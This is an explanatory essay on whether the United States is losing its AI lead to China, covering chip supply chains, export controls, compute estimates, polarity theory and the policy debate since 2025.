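# Is the United States losing its lead in AI? Competition with China and the balance of power

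## How AI is built, and who builds it in the United States and China

Most of the world's strongest AI comes from companies in the United States and China. The American companies are ahead. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) estimated the gap between the two countries' best models at several months or more. The United States also has far more of the specialised chips that AI needs. Critics of American policy since 2025 say that the government is undermining this lead by allowing chip sales to China, limiting immigration, cutting research budgets and quarrelling with allies. Defenders reply that the government is pursuing the lead in a different way, or that the critics are measuring the wrong thing. Much of the dispute depends on who can make and pay for a few kinds of machine.

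### Training a model and running it

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, which start out random. During training, computers pass an enormous body of text through the function in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, they compare the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one and adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training use worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers to turn the text predictor into a model that can answer questions or write software. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

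Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its parameters. The computer processes the user's request and then produces a reply one token at a time.

Training and inference both require vast amounts of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a single chip would need close to a century. Ten thousand could in principle finish in four days, but in practice they would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Inference takes only about two operations per parameter and token, but it continues for as long as people use the model, and an AI agent that works on a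 task for hours generates tokens throughout.

This computing power is called compute, and it is expensive. In *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, one of the main American developers, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

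Developers buy so much compute because larger models, trained on more data with more compute, tend to perform better even without much change in the method, as Our World in Data explains. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the gains as consistent. This is an observed pattern, though, and compute is not the only thing that improves a model. A developer short of chips can look for ways to get the same result with less computation, and Chan notes that Chinese developers have had to do so. They rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the model's parameters, and the Chinese company DeepSeek devised a less compute-intensive form of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in a text. American developers can adopt such methods too and run them on more chips, so efficiency eases a shortage of compute but does not eliminate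 it.

### One chip, from design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia, an American company, leads this stage, and its chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, AMD competes with Nvidia for outside customers, and Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese line. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer, and companies such as Nvidia employ tens of thousands of people, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

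China can design AI chips, but its designers must suit them to the factories and memory available to them. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank each of the two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI found that the most powerful version of the chip performs about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

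A factory then prints the design onto a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 30 centimetres across, by shining light through a patterned mask. This is called photolithography. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) describes the two kinds of machine that matter here. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, focus the light through a layer of ultra-pure water. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns, and only ASML, a Dutch company, has developed a commercial one. Each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. China has none of ASML's EUV machines. The United States pressed the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019, and export controls have kept the machines out of China ever since.

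An export control is a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before it sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these rules. In January 2026 it issued one that allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

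China is trying to build its own lithography machines of both kinds. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, that it has begun to produce immersion DUV machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives a target of five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Weeks before Li's report, Low and colleagues had taken the mid-2030s as their starting point for when such machines would enter large-scale commercial use in China. Five a year is far from large-scale use, so the news does not refute their date, but it is a reason to lean towards the earlier side of it.

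Their starting point for commercial EUV machines was the late 2030s. China has a prototype machine, but it has made no chips, according to James. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, says it will bring an EUV light source, which is only one part of the machine, to market in three to five years, but the light source's reported performance falls far short of what a factory needs. The experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

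TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send it their designs. The nearest Chinese equivalent, SMIC, has to use DUV machines. To print fine patterns, it prints a single layer in several passes, which raises costs and ruins more chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited yields (the share of chips that work) of under 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC on comparable processes. SMIC's transistors, the switches that do the computing, are also larger. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030.

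AI chips need fast memory. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, and if they arrive slowly, the processor sits idle. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and America's Micron took 18%, according to figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

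CXMT, China's largest maker of conventional memory, is only now entering the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In late October it was preparing limited production of HBM3E, the generation that earns most HBM revenue, but only 20% to 30% of its chips met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. A month later, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

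For a time, Huawei could fill both gaps with foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled large numbers of these parts, partly through a shell company and smuggling, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year, half of them with a slower kind of memory. Huawei designed those chips for the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's request and memory speed matters less. About 240,000 others depend on Chinese-made HBM, though that estimate may be too high, because CXMT was producing little of it in the autumn.

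Analysts disagree about which gap holds China back most. In April, Chan pointed to the shortage of advanced factory capacity. Epoch AI points to memory, and expects the weakness of individual chips to become the main problem from about 2028. This autumn's news fits Epoch AI's view better. Reuters reported that Chinese AI chipmakers have struggled to get enough advanced memory to raise their output, and have turned to unofficial channels where it can cost several times more. The two shortages are related, since the export controls also keep CXMT from buying some of the best chipmaking equipment.

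The last step in the factory is packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does this for Nvidia. China is strong in packaging because foreign chip companies have sent it this work for decades. Huawei hopes to use that skill to stack processor dies vertically to make up for its larger transistors. It plans its first such AI chip for 2030. Nvidia will probably stack denser dies two years earlier.

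Finished chips go into data centres, which supply power, cooling and the fast links that let thousands of chips work on one job. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, that cost an estimated $6.4 billion. It has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and provides as much compute as 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

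Horinger runs on Huawei's own chips, so the figure of 81,000 is a conversion into H100-equivalents, a unit analysts use to add up chips of different kinds. They divide each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiply by the number of chips. For example, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

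H100-equivalents compare chips by their specifications, which can overstate or understate how useful Huawei's chips are. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia has refined since 2007, and Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. However, the best Ascend 950 moves data in and out of memory about as fast as an H100. H100-equivalents leave out this speed, which matters a good deal for inference.

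### The developers and their money

Five companies lead in the United States. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta (the owner of Facebook) makes Muse, and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, makes Grok. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, whose models carry the company's name; Alibaba, an online retail and cloud company, which makes Qwen; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; Z.ai, which makes GLM; and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which makes Doubao.

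Private money funds nearly all of the American effort. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising income. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and metered access to their models and raise the rest from investors, including large cloud companies that also rent them compute. The biggest sums go into data centres. According to Chan, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Not all of that serves the five developers, since cloud companies have many other customers.

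Chinese budgets are far smaller. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft's AI investment came to about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Start-ups such as Moonshot lack the large established businesses that support Alibaba and ByteDance, and Chan counts their limited capital and the export controls among the reasons they have so little compute. The Chinese state also financially supports makers of chipmaking equipment and has set up a $138 billion national venture capital fund. AI for robots and other physical machines is a key target of the fund, though it is not for AI alone.

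American and Chinese developers also tend to release their models differently. Most top American models are closed: the company keeps the parameters on computers it controls, and customers pay to send requests. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the parameters, also called weights. Anyone with enough hardware can download such a model, run it without paying the developer, and train it further for their own purposes. The developer cannot take it back. Chan observes that closed release has earned American companies much more direct revenue, while open release has attracted cost-conscious programmers to Chinese models. Some American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, have also published open-weight models. Even a free model needs chips to run, and a large model with many users needs many of them.

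## What counts as a lead, and what makes a world multipolar

Which country is ahead in AI depends on what one counts. *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), a conversation between a Carnegie Endowment scholar and a former Pentagon policy chief, divides the competition into several races: to build the most advanced AI, to use it throughout the economy, to use it in government and to spread it to other countries. Kahl thought the United States had the most advanced AI, but that China was much closer or winning in almost every other race.

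### Four kinds of lead

A capability lead means one country's best models are better than another's. Analysts often measure it by how many months ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. A compute lead means a country owns, or can use, more computing power. A country has an adoption lead if its companies, workers and government use AI more widely and get more out of it. It has an export lead if the rest of the world relies more on its chips, models and cloud services than on its rival's.

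A country can lead in AI capability without leading in adoption or exports. Suppose Country A has the best models in the world, a year ahead of Country B's. A's hospitals and banks hardly use them, because regulators have not approved them and staff do not trust them, and A's government lets few foreigners buy access because it fears theft. B's factories and tax offices use B's models, and sixty other countries have built services on them. A has the capability lead, while B has the adoption and export leads. Either country could lead in compute, since A needs a great deal for training and B needs a great deal for inference.

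Whether A is "ahead" depends on what it wants AI for. If its models can find security flaws in B's computer networks that B's own models miss, A has a real advantage, even if only a few hundred people ever use its models. But models with so few users would do little to raise A's productivity or its influence over other governments.

The Soviet Union was once in something like A's position. Lind (2024) writes in *Back to Bipolarity* that in the early Cold War it led the world in chemistry, mathematics and physics and built first-rate space and nuclear technology, while its people went without basic consumer goods. Governments can also trade one lead for another. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). Such a ban may protect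 a capability lead, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

Kahl himself worried about a different split, in which the United States would keep the best models and sell AI services to most of the world, while China became much better at using AI to make physical things.

### Size and trend

"Losing its lead" can mean that a lead is shrinking or that it has gone. In November 2025 Kahl put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and said that a year or two earlier the gap would have been one or two years. By that estimate, the American lead had shrunk a lot but still existed. Measuring the gap in months also leaves out how fast both sides are progressing. A six-month gap may be hard to notice when progress is slow, but when progress is fast it may separate a model that can do a day's work unsupervised from one that cannot.

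A country's lead in compute can shrink as a ratio while growing as a difference. Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, and two years later they have 40 million and 10 million. The American lead has fallen from five times to four times but grown from 8 million to 30 million. The ratio is probably the better guide to who can train the stronger model, because performance tends to improve with each multiplication of compute. The difference is more useful for judging how many extra users or AI agents a country can serve.

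Relative decline differs from absolute decline, because a country can fall relative to another while its own economy grows. American GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces in a year) rose from $15.0 trillion in 2010 to $21.4 trillion in 2020, without adjusting for inflation. Over the same decade, China's GDP rose from 41% of the American figure to 71%. The trend has since reversed, at least at market exchange rates. Figures from the International Monetary Fund's twice-yearly forecast, the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), put China's GDP at 66% of the American level this year. A comparison that starts in 2010 therefore shows American decline, while one that starts in 2020 shows a modest recovery.

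The argument about the American lead in AI is over whether China is gaining on the United States. Hardly anyone thinks the United States is in absolute decline in AI, since its models are getting better and its stock of chips is growing.

### Counting great powers

Some critics fear that if the United States lost its lead in AI, the balance of power between states would also change. Political scientists describe that balance by its polarity, the number of great powers in the world. A unipolar world has one, a bipolar world has two and a multipolar world has three or more.

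Scholars disagree about what makes a state a great power. John Mearsheimer, as Lind reports, asks whether it could put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state. Nuno Monteiro sets a stricter test, under which a great power must be able to sustain operations in another region, without help, at a level similar to the strongest state's. An older disagreement is over whether power means getting the results one wants or having the resources to pursue them.

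Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) did most to popularise polarity, ranked states by population and territory, natural resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. A state's rank depended on all of these, so excelling in one was not enough. He counted only two great powers after 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union, though other scholars also included Britain, France or China.

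Scholars expect different dangers depending on how many powers there are. Waltz thought a world with two powers was more stable than one with several, because each of several powers has to guess which side the others will take. Barry Posen was less reassured by bipolarity, which he called "a system of chronic overreaction".

In a 1990–91 *Foreign Affairs* essay, the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the period after the Cold War "the unipolar moment". He expected other powers to match the United States eventually, perhaps in a generation. Many leaders now think this has happened. Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* lists UN Secretary-General António Guterres, French President Emmanuel Macron and Russian President Vladimir Putin among them, but argues that they are wrong.

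In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue that a multipolar world needs at least three roughly matched states at the top, and that no third state comes close to the United States or China. They also deny that China is a match for the United States, mainly because of technology. American companies took 53% of worldwide profits in high-tech industries, compared with 6% for Chinese companies. The United States received $125 billion a year for the use of its intellectual property, over ten times as much as China. Brooks and Wohlforth also counted 13 kinds of military system, such as nuclear submarines and heavy transport planes, that let a country control the air, the open sea and space. China had more than a third of the American capability in only two of them. They call this balance of power "partial unipolarity", to distinguish it from the "total unipolarity" of the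 1990s.

These figures are several years old, and profits are an awkward measure in AI because Chinese developers give away many of their models. The main objection, though, was to the standard of rough parity. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, Shifrinson (2023) points out that Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan counted as great powers although both were far weaker than the strongest state of their time. A great power needs technology good enough to affect other powers' decisions, even if it isn't the best. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that by this standard Ukraine and Iran would qualify too. Every period would then be multipolar, and multipolarity could no longer explain why periods differ.

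In replies printed alongside Shifrinson's, others questioned what to count. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, proposed the European Union as a third pole. Its GDP was then slightly smaller than China's and is now slightly larger, at $22.8 trillion against $21.5 trillion by the IMF's figures for 2026. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that the EU cannot direct its members' armed forces as a state can, which seems decisive if polarity is about war. Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, argued that a state can be very important because it controls something others need. His example was Singapore, with its port and oil refineries, but the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, are stronger examples in AI. Neither is on any list of great powers, but each could stop work on most of the world's leading chips.

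Lind tried to set the threshold using historical data. She compared the states that scholars generally regard as great powers between 1820 and 1990 with the leading state in each decade. Most were much weaker than the leader. The median great power had 27% of the leader's GDP and 48% of its military spending, and the Soviet Union at its peak had only about 44% of American GDP. China's military spending is about 32% of America's, within the 23% to 105% range for the middle half of past great powers, and its economy is well above the usual range. Lind concludes that the world is bipolar. She excludes Japan and Germany because they have the economies of great powers but not the armed forces, and India and Russia because their military spending is far too low.

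Lind's list rests on scholars' judgment, and a quarter of past great powers fell below her middle range, so falling below it does not by itself rule a state out. Still, comparing a state with past great powers is a better test than requiring parity, which would have disqualified the Soviet Union.

Brooks and Wohlforth find one great power and Lind finds two, so if China overtook the United States in AI, the world would become more bipolar. It would become multipolar only if a third state, or a Europe that acted as one, also became a great power.

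### Beckley's measure, worked for 2026

Much of this disagreement is about how to measure an economy. A poor country with a vast population can have a large GDP but little to spare, because most of what its people produce goes to feeding, housing and policing them. Measures that ignore this can mislead. The Composite Index of National Capability, which combines six indicators of population, economic output and military strength, showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, when the Soviets were falling behind technologically.

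Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), proposed to measure a country's net resources instead: what it has left after meeting such costs. No statistic records this directly, so Beckley used a simple substitute, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. GDP per head is GDP divided by population, which means that

score = GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population.

The table applies this to the IMF's GDP figures for 2026. The populations, about 342 million for the United States and 1,405 million for China, follow from the IMF figures for 2025 in Statistics Times' *Projected GDP Ranking*. The middle column converts Chinese output into dollars at the market exchange rate. The last column uses purchasing-power parity (PPP), which values the same goods at the same US dollar prices in both countries, so the American figures are the same in both columns.

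| | United States | China, market rates | China, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $32.6 trillion | $21.5 trillion | $44.6 trillion |
| GDP per head | $95,500 | $15,300 | $31,700 |
| GDP, as % of US | 100 | 66 | 136 |
| Beckley's score, as % of US | 100 | 11 | 45 |

China has a ninth of America's net resources when GDP is measured at market exchange rates, and nearly half when it is measured at purchasing power parity (PPP). Using PPP roughly doubles China's GDP, and because the formula squares GDP, China's score more than quadruples.

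DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* argues that purchasing power parity (PPP) is generally a much better guide to economic power than exchange rates. For AI, the right measure depends on what a country is buying. Chinese developers pay local prices for labor and electricity, so PPP is the right measure for those costs. Nvidia's chips and ASML's machines sell at world prices, so the exchange rate matters for them, and export controls prevent China from buying some of them at all.

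Even the PPP score does not settle whether China is a great power, because China can be far behind the United States and still stronger than most of the great powers of the past two centuries. Beckley, using 2011 data, concluded that China lagged far behind the United States. Lind calculated the same score for past great powers, also at PPP, and found a median of 15% of the leader's. The Soviet Union's score could not have been much above 16%, since its GDP never exceeded about 44% of America's and its GDP per head never exceeded 37%. Lind put China at 36% in 2023. Her price base is different, so the rise to 45% is not all growth.

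Lind also objects that GDP per head is an average, which matters directly for AI. About 50 million people live in Beijing and Shanghai, where incomes are far above the national figure. A country can build frontier models with engineers in a few rich cities, even if its villages are poor, so Beckley's measure probably understates China's strength in AI. The measure is more useful for judging how long a country could sustain an expensive competition on many fronts.

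India has nearly 1.5 billion people, but by the same calculation it scores about 8% of the American level at purchasing power parity and less than 1% at market exchange rates. This gives little support to those who already see India as a third pole.

### A multipolar world with two AI powers

History suggests that the world could be multipolar overall but bipolar in AI, because the balance of power in one weapon or technology can differ from the overall balance. Al Majalla's article gives two examples. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany raced each other to build Dreadnought battleships in a world with several other great powers. During the Cold War, the world stayed bipolar even though Britain, France, China and others acquired their own nuclear weapons.

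Waltz would have objected to the phrase "bipolar in AI", because he ranked states by all their capabilities together. The phrase is still useful for describing one industry, if it is clear which part of the industry it covers. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, but much of the supply chain behind their chips is elsewhere. Middle powers, which have real resources for AI but far fewer than either country, are also investing to reduce their dependence on both. If the American capability lead became very large, "unipolar in AI" would be the better description, even in a world with two great powers.

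AI would change the general count only if it strengthened the other things on Waltz's list, above all economies and armed forces. A country with excellent models but neither of those would be like Japan in 1980. By Lind's figures, Japan then scored 32% of the American level on Beckley's measure, more than most past great powers. But its military spending was 6% of America's, and few people called it a great power.

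### What losing the lead would look like

The capability lead is shrinking if the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by fewer months over several rounds of releases, on tests that developers could not train for. The lead is gone if a Chinese model ranks first across a broad range of tasks and the next American release does not retake first place. A single Chinese model that matches an older American one at coding would not show either. How China closes the gap also matters. Some developers use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can help a follower stay close, but it is a poor way to overtake because it depends on having a stronger model to learn from.

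For compute, the key figure is the ratio between the two countries' totals, with China's including chips that its companies rent remotely in data centres elsewhere. If China's total grows by a larger percentage than America's for several years, the United States is losing its compute lead. Record output at Huawei would not be enough to show this, because the American total might be growing faster.

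Adoption is harder to observe, because companies can use AI widely without gaining much from it. Surveys with the same questions in both countries can show whose companies use AI more. The gains should appear in output per worker, but slowly, and they are hard to separate from everything else that affects productivity. If Chinese companies both used AI more and gained more from it, the United States would be behind in adoption however good its models were. In some industries, such as manufacturing, the United States may never have led in adoption.

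The export lead depends on whose chips, models and cloud services governments and companies in other countries choose when they build something new. A shift would show up in new contracts sooner than in the total already in use. Downloads are weak evidence, because someone can run a free Chinese model on Nvidia chips and never deal with the model's developer again. Revenue understates adoption, because it leaves out most use of free models.

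Evidence that the lead is shrinking would not show that American policy caused it, since China might have gained ground whatever Washington did. The critics also have to show that the lead would have been larger under different policies. For example, they would have to show that the chips Nvidia sells to China under licence give Chinese developers computing power they could not have got by making, renting or smuggling chips.

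## The argument that American policy has given up the lead

Critics of American policy since 2025 include Democrats, Republicans and people who would rather nobody raced to build advanced AI at all. Most of their arguments fit one pattern:

1. The United States leads in AI now.
2. Its lead rests on things that policy can keep or lose, above all compute.
3. Since 2025, American policy has let those things go.
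4. Losing them will cost the United States its lead.
5. The lead matters for national power.

Later sections examine the evidence for each premise. The conclusion depends on all five, some of which the administration accepts. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) states that America leads the world in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, and that advanced compute matters to the economy and the armed forces. The main dispute is over what keeps the United States ahead and whether the government is giving it up.

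### The critics

In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, responded that the government was "determined to lose the AI race in the name of winning" it. He said it was putting tariffs on allies, discouraging foreign researchers from coming and cutting support for nuclear power that data centres could use. It was also preparing to sell large numbers of chips to Gulf states, which he did not trust to keep the chips from China.

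Mowshowitz argued mainly that having chips matters more than making them. In his view, Nvidia's dominance helps the United States mainly because American companies get to use the chips, so selling them to a rival to protect Nvidia's market share would give away that benefit. Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares, added that the company did not need the sales, because American and allied customers would buy every chip it could make. He conceded that the diffusion rule had put some friendly countries in too low a tier.

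He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) fairly soon, and he sees the race as being about who builds it. If superintelligence is a long way off, he writes, AI is a more ordinary technology and the race matters much less, though he would still want America to keep its compute.

Mowshowitz also thinks that building superintelligence too early could kill everyone. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked in the comments why someone who believed this would help the racers race better. He argued that if they were damaging their own chances, advising them to stop doing so might only make international cooperation harder. Another commenter, called orthonormal, replied that Mowshowitz was arguing conditionally that anyone who wants America to build superintelligence before China should also want rules that make it harder for China to catch up. This makes Mowshowitz's position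 consistent, but it does not address Ngo's worry about the effects of his advice. Ngo doubted that the weakening of the American lead was worth stopping, though he did not deny that American policy was causing it.

By December 2025 the argument had moved to sales to China itself. That month Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there. Three scholars at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, criticised the decision in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. Michael Horowitz considered the decision alongside the new National Security Strategy, which in his view no longer treated China as a strategic competitor in every area. He concluded that Washington was becoming more dovish and that one side was winning an argument inside the administration.

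Chris McGuire pointed out that since 2022 the United States had aimed to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI, a phrase from a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. McGuire thought the H200 decision effectively ended that policy. He also thought chips were the only part of AI in which the United States still led China.

Zongyuan Zoe Liu argued that by imposing restrictions and then relaxing them, the United States had pushed China towards self-reliance and taught it that Washington backs down under pressure. Her criticism would hold even if the chips made little difference.

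Two of the critics, Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, had handled China policy in Trump's first White House. In *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, 2025), they called for an end to sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip.

The Oxford economist Frey (2025), in *Trump hurting America's technological lead*, is more worried about decline at home than about China. He traces American innovation to research institutions, foreign talent, competition between companies, venture capital and an impartial state. He argues that the administration is weakening all of them through research cuts, visa restrictions, tariffs whose exemptions reward lobbying, and a plan to replace career officials with loyalists. If Frey is right, the advantage in chips that McGuire describes is a product of these institutions and would eventually weaken too.

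Decay of this kind would take years to show, so a large American lead in 2026 does not refute Frey. His shorter-term forecast that tariffs and higher borrowing costs would leave start-ups short of money has held up poorly, at least in AI. Anthropic, founded in 2021, now spends billions of dollars on compute every quarter. Frey also says competition began weakening decades ago, which policy since 2025 cannot explain. He sees similar trouble in China, where the state increasingly favours politically reliable companies, so both countries could decay without the American lead shrinking.

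### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is among the most detailed versions of the argument. It divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (whose models are best), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (keeping politics stable while AI changes the economy). The first three correspond to leads in capability, adoption and exports. Anthropic considers compute necessary for all four, so *2028* does not list it as a separate front.

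Anthropic argues that a compute lead compounds. With more compute, a developer can run more experiments, find better methods, and use the resulting models to help build the next ones. Anthropic believes Chinese developers have stayed close despite this because they are talented and have two ways around the controls. They get American chips through smuggling or remote access, and they distil American models. If the United States and its allies closed both routes, Anthropic thinks they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

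In the first scenario for 2028, Washington has closed these routes, and abilities that appear in new American models that year do not reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the routes are still open, Washington has loosened its chip controls, and China gains the advantage without ever having the best model. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has put them to use faster at home. Since American chips meet much of its domestic demand, it can export its own older chips together with cheap models.

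Anthropic gives no calculation for its estimate of 12 to 24 months, which assumes that governments can stop smuggling and distillation. They have not managed to do so yet. Anthropic also believes the gap in compute is widening, and it praises the administration's drive to export American AI, so its paper is better read as a warning than as a claim that the United States has already given up its lead.

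Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict. It also needs enormous amounts of compute, and its suppliers cannot buy chips that go to China. Its estimate of what restrictions would achieve therefore needs checking by people who would not gain from them.

### What "given up" could mean

A government might give up a lead because it thinks it no longer needs one, because it wants to keep the lead but misjudges how, or because it wants a different lead from the one its critics have in mind.

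The case for a deliberate retreat could start with Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. In a January 2025 interview, he called a world with a single great power "an anomaly" left by the end of the Cold War, and said the world was always going to return to having several, naming China "and to some extent Russia". Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, found this hard to reconcile with a strategy of keeping America supreme, but noted that Rubio had not proposed to end that strategy. In the same interview, according to ThePrint's *21st-century history will be about what happened between US, China*, Rubio said that China wanted to become the most powerful country "at our expense" and that "we're going to address it". He was describing a change in the balance of power that he intended to resist at least in part.

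Rubio has since been more emphatic. In a July press release (White House, 2025), he said America "must continue to be the dominant force in artificial intelligence". In his *Statement before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, Rubio (2026) said that "America should lead the world", though always in its own interests.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Two parts of the plan bear on China. The government would export American chips, models and applications to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It would also deny compute to adversaries by checking the location of chips, watching for diversion and controlling more of the parts that go into chipmaking machines. The plan doesn't look like a retreat, but the later H200 decision looks like a departure from it.

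The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is more ambiguous. It rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and describes the American and Chinese economies as near-peers. But it also says that having American technology and standards, particularly in AI, "drive the world forward" is a vital interest, and it calls economic and technological preeminence the surest way to prevent a large war. It adds that trade with China should focus on things that are not sensitive, which seems to exclude advanced AI chips.

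On immigration, however, the strategy does record a deliberate choice. In it, the administration refuses to open the labour market in the name of finding "global talent" where this would undercut American workers. It is knowingly putting those workers ahead of something Frey considers essential to the lead, although it may not expect the lead to suffer much.

Public documents are weak evidence of intent, since no government would announce that it planned to lose. Actions that carry risks are better evidence. The Commerce Department's brief ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's best models put an American company's foreign business at risk. A government that no longer cared about having the best models would have had little reason to impose the ban. Deliberate retreat is therefore the least plausible interpretation. The administration may still have miscalculated, depending on whether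 its idea of winning is sound.

### Winning as market share

*Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (Hiscott, 2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI: "Winning the AI race = market share." For David Sacks, then Trump's "AI czar", winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", where the stack is everything from chips to finished applications. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described this as a marked change from Biden's reliance on restrictions and noted that the diffusion rule had angered allies (CNAS, 2025).

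The case for market share rests on doubt that the race has a finish line. Many of Biden's officials feared that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most things people can, would gain lasting dominance, so delaying China by even a few months seemed very valuable. Krishnan calls the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, being a few months ahead matters less than providing the system everyone else builds on. Programmers learn its software, companies design products for it, and the sales pay for the next generation of chips.

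Restrictions on chip exports can help China. A country that cannot get American chips, or has to work through nearly 200 pages of rules to get them, has a reason to buy Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, compares this to 5G mobile networks. He says other countries bought Huawei's equipment because the United States had no suitable package to sell them.

Supporters apply the same reasoning to China. DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia when its training run on Huawei's chips failed. If Chinese developers could not buy from Nvidia at all, they would have to fix such problems, and Huawei would have a captive market to pay for the improvements. If they can buy older Nvidia chips, many will probably stay with Nvidia's software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".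 Liu opposed the sales, but she observed that American restrictions pushed China towards self-reliance, which gives this argument some support.

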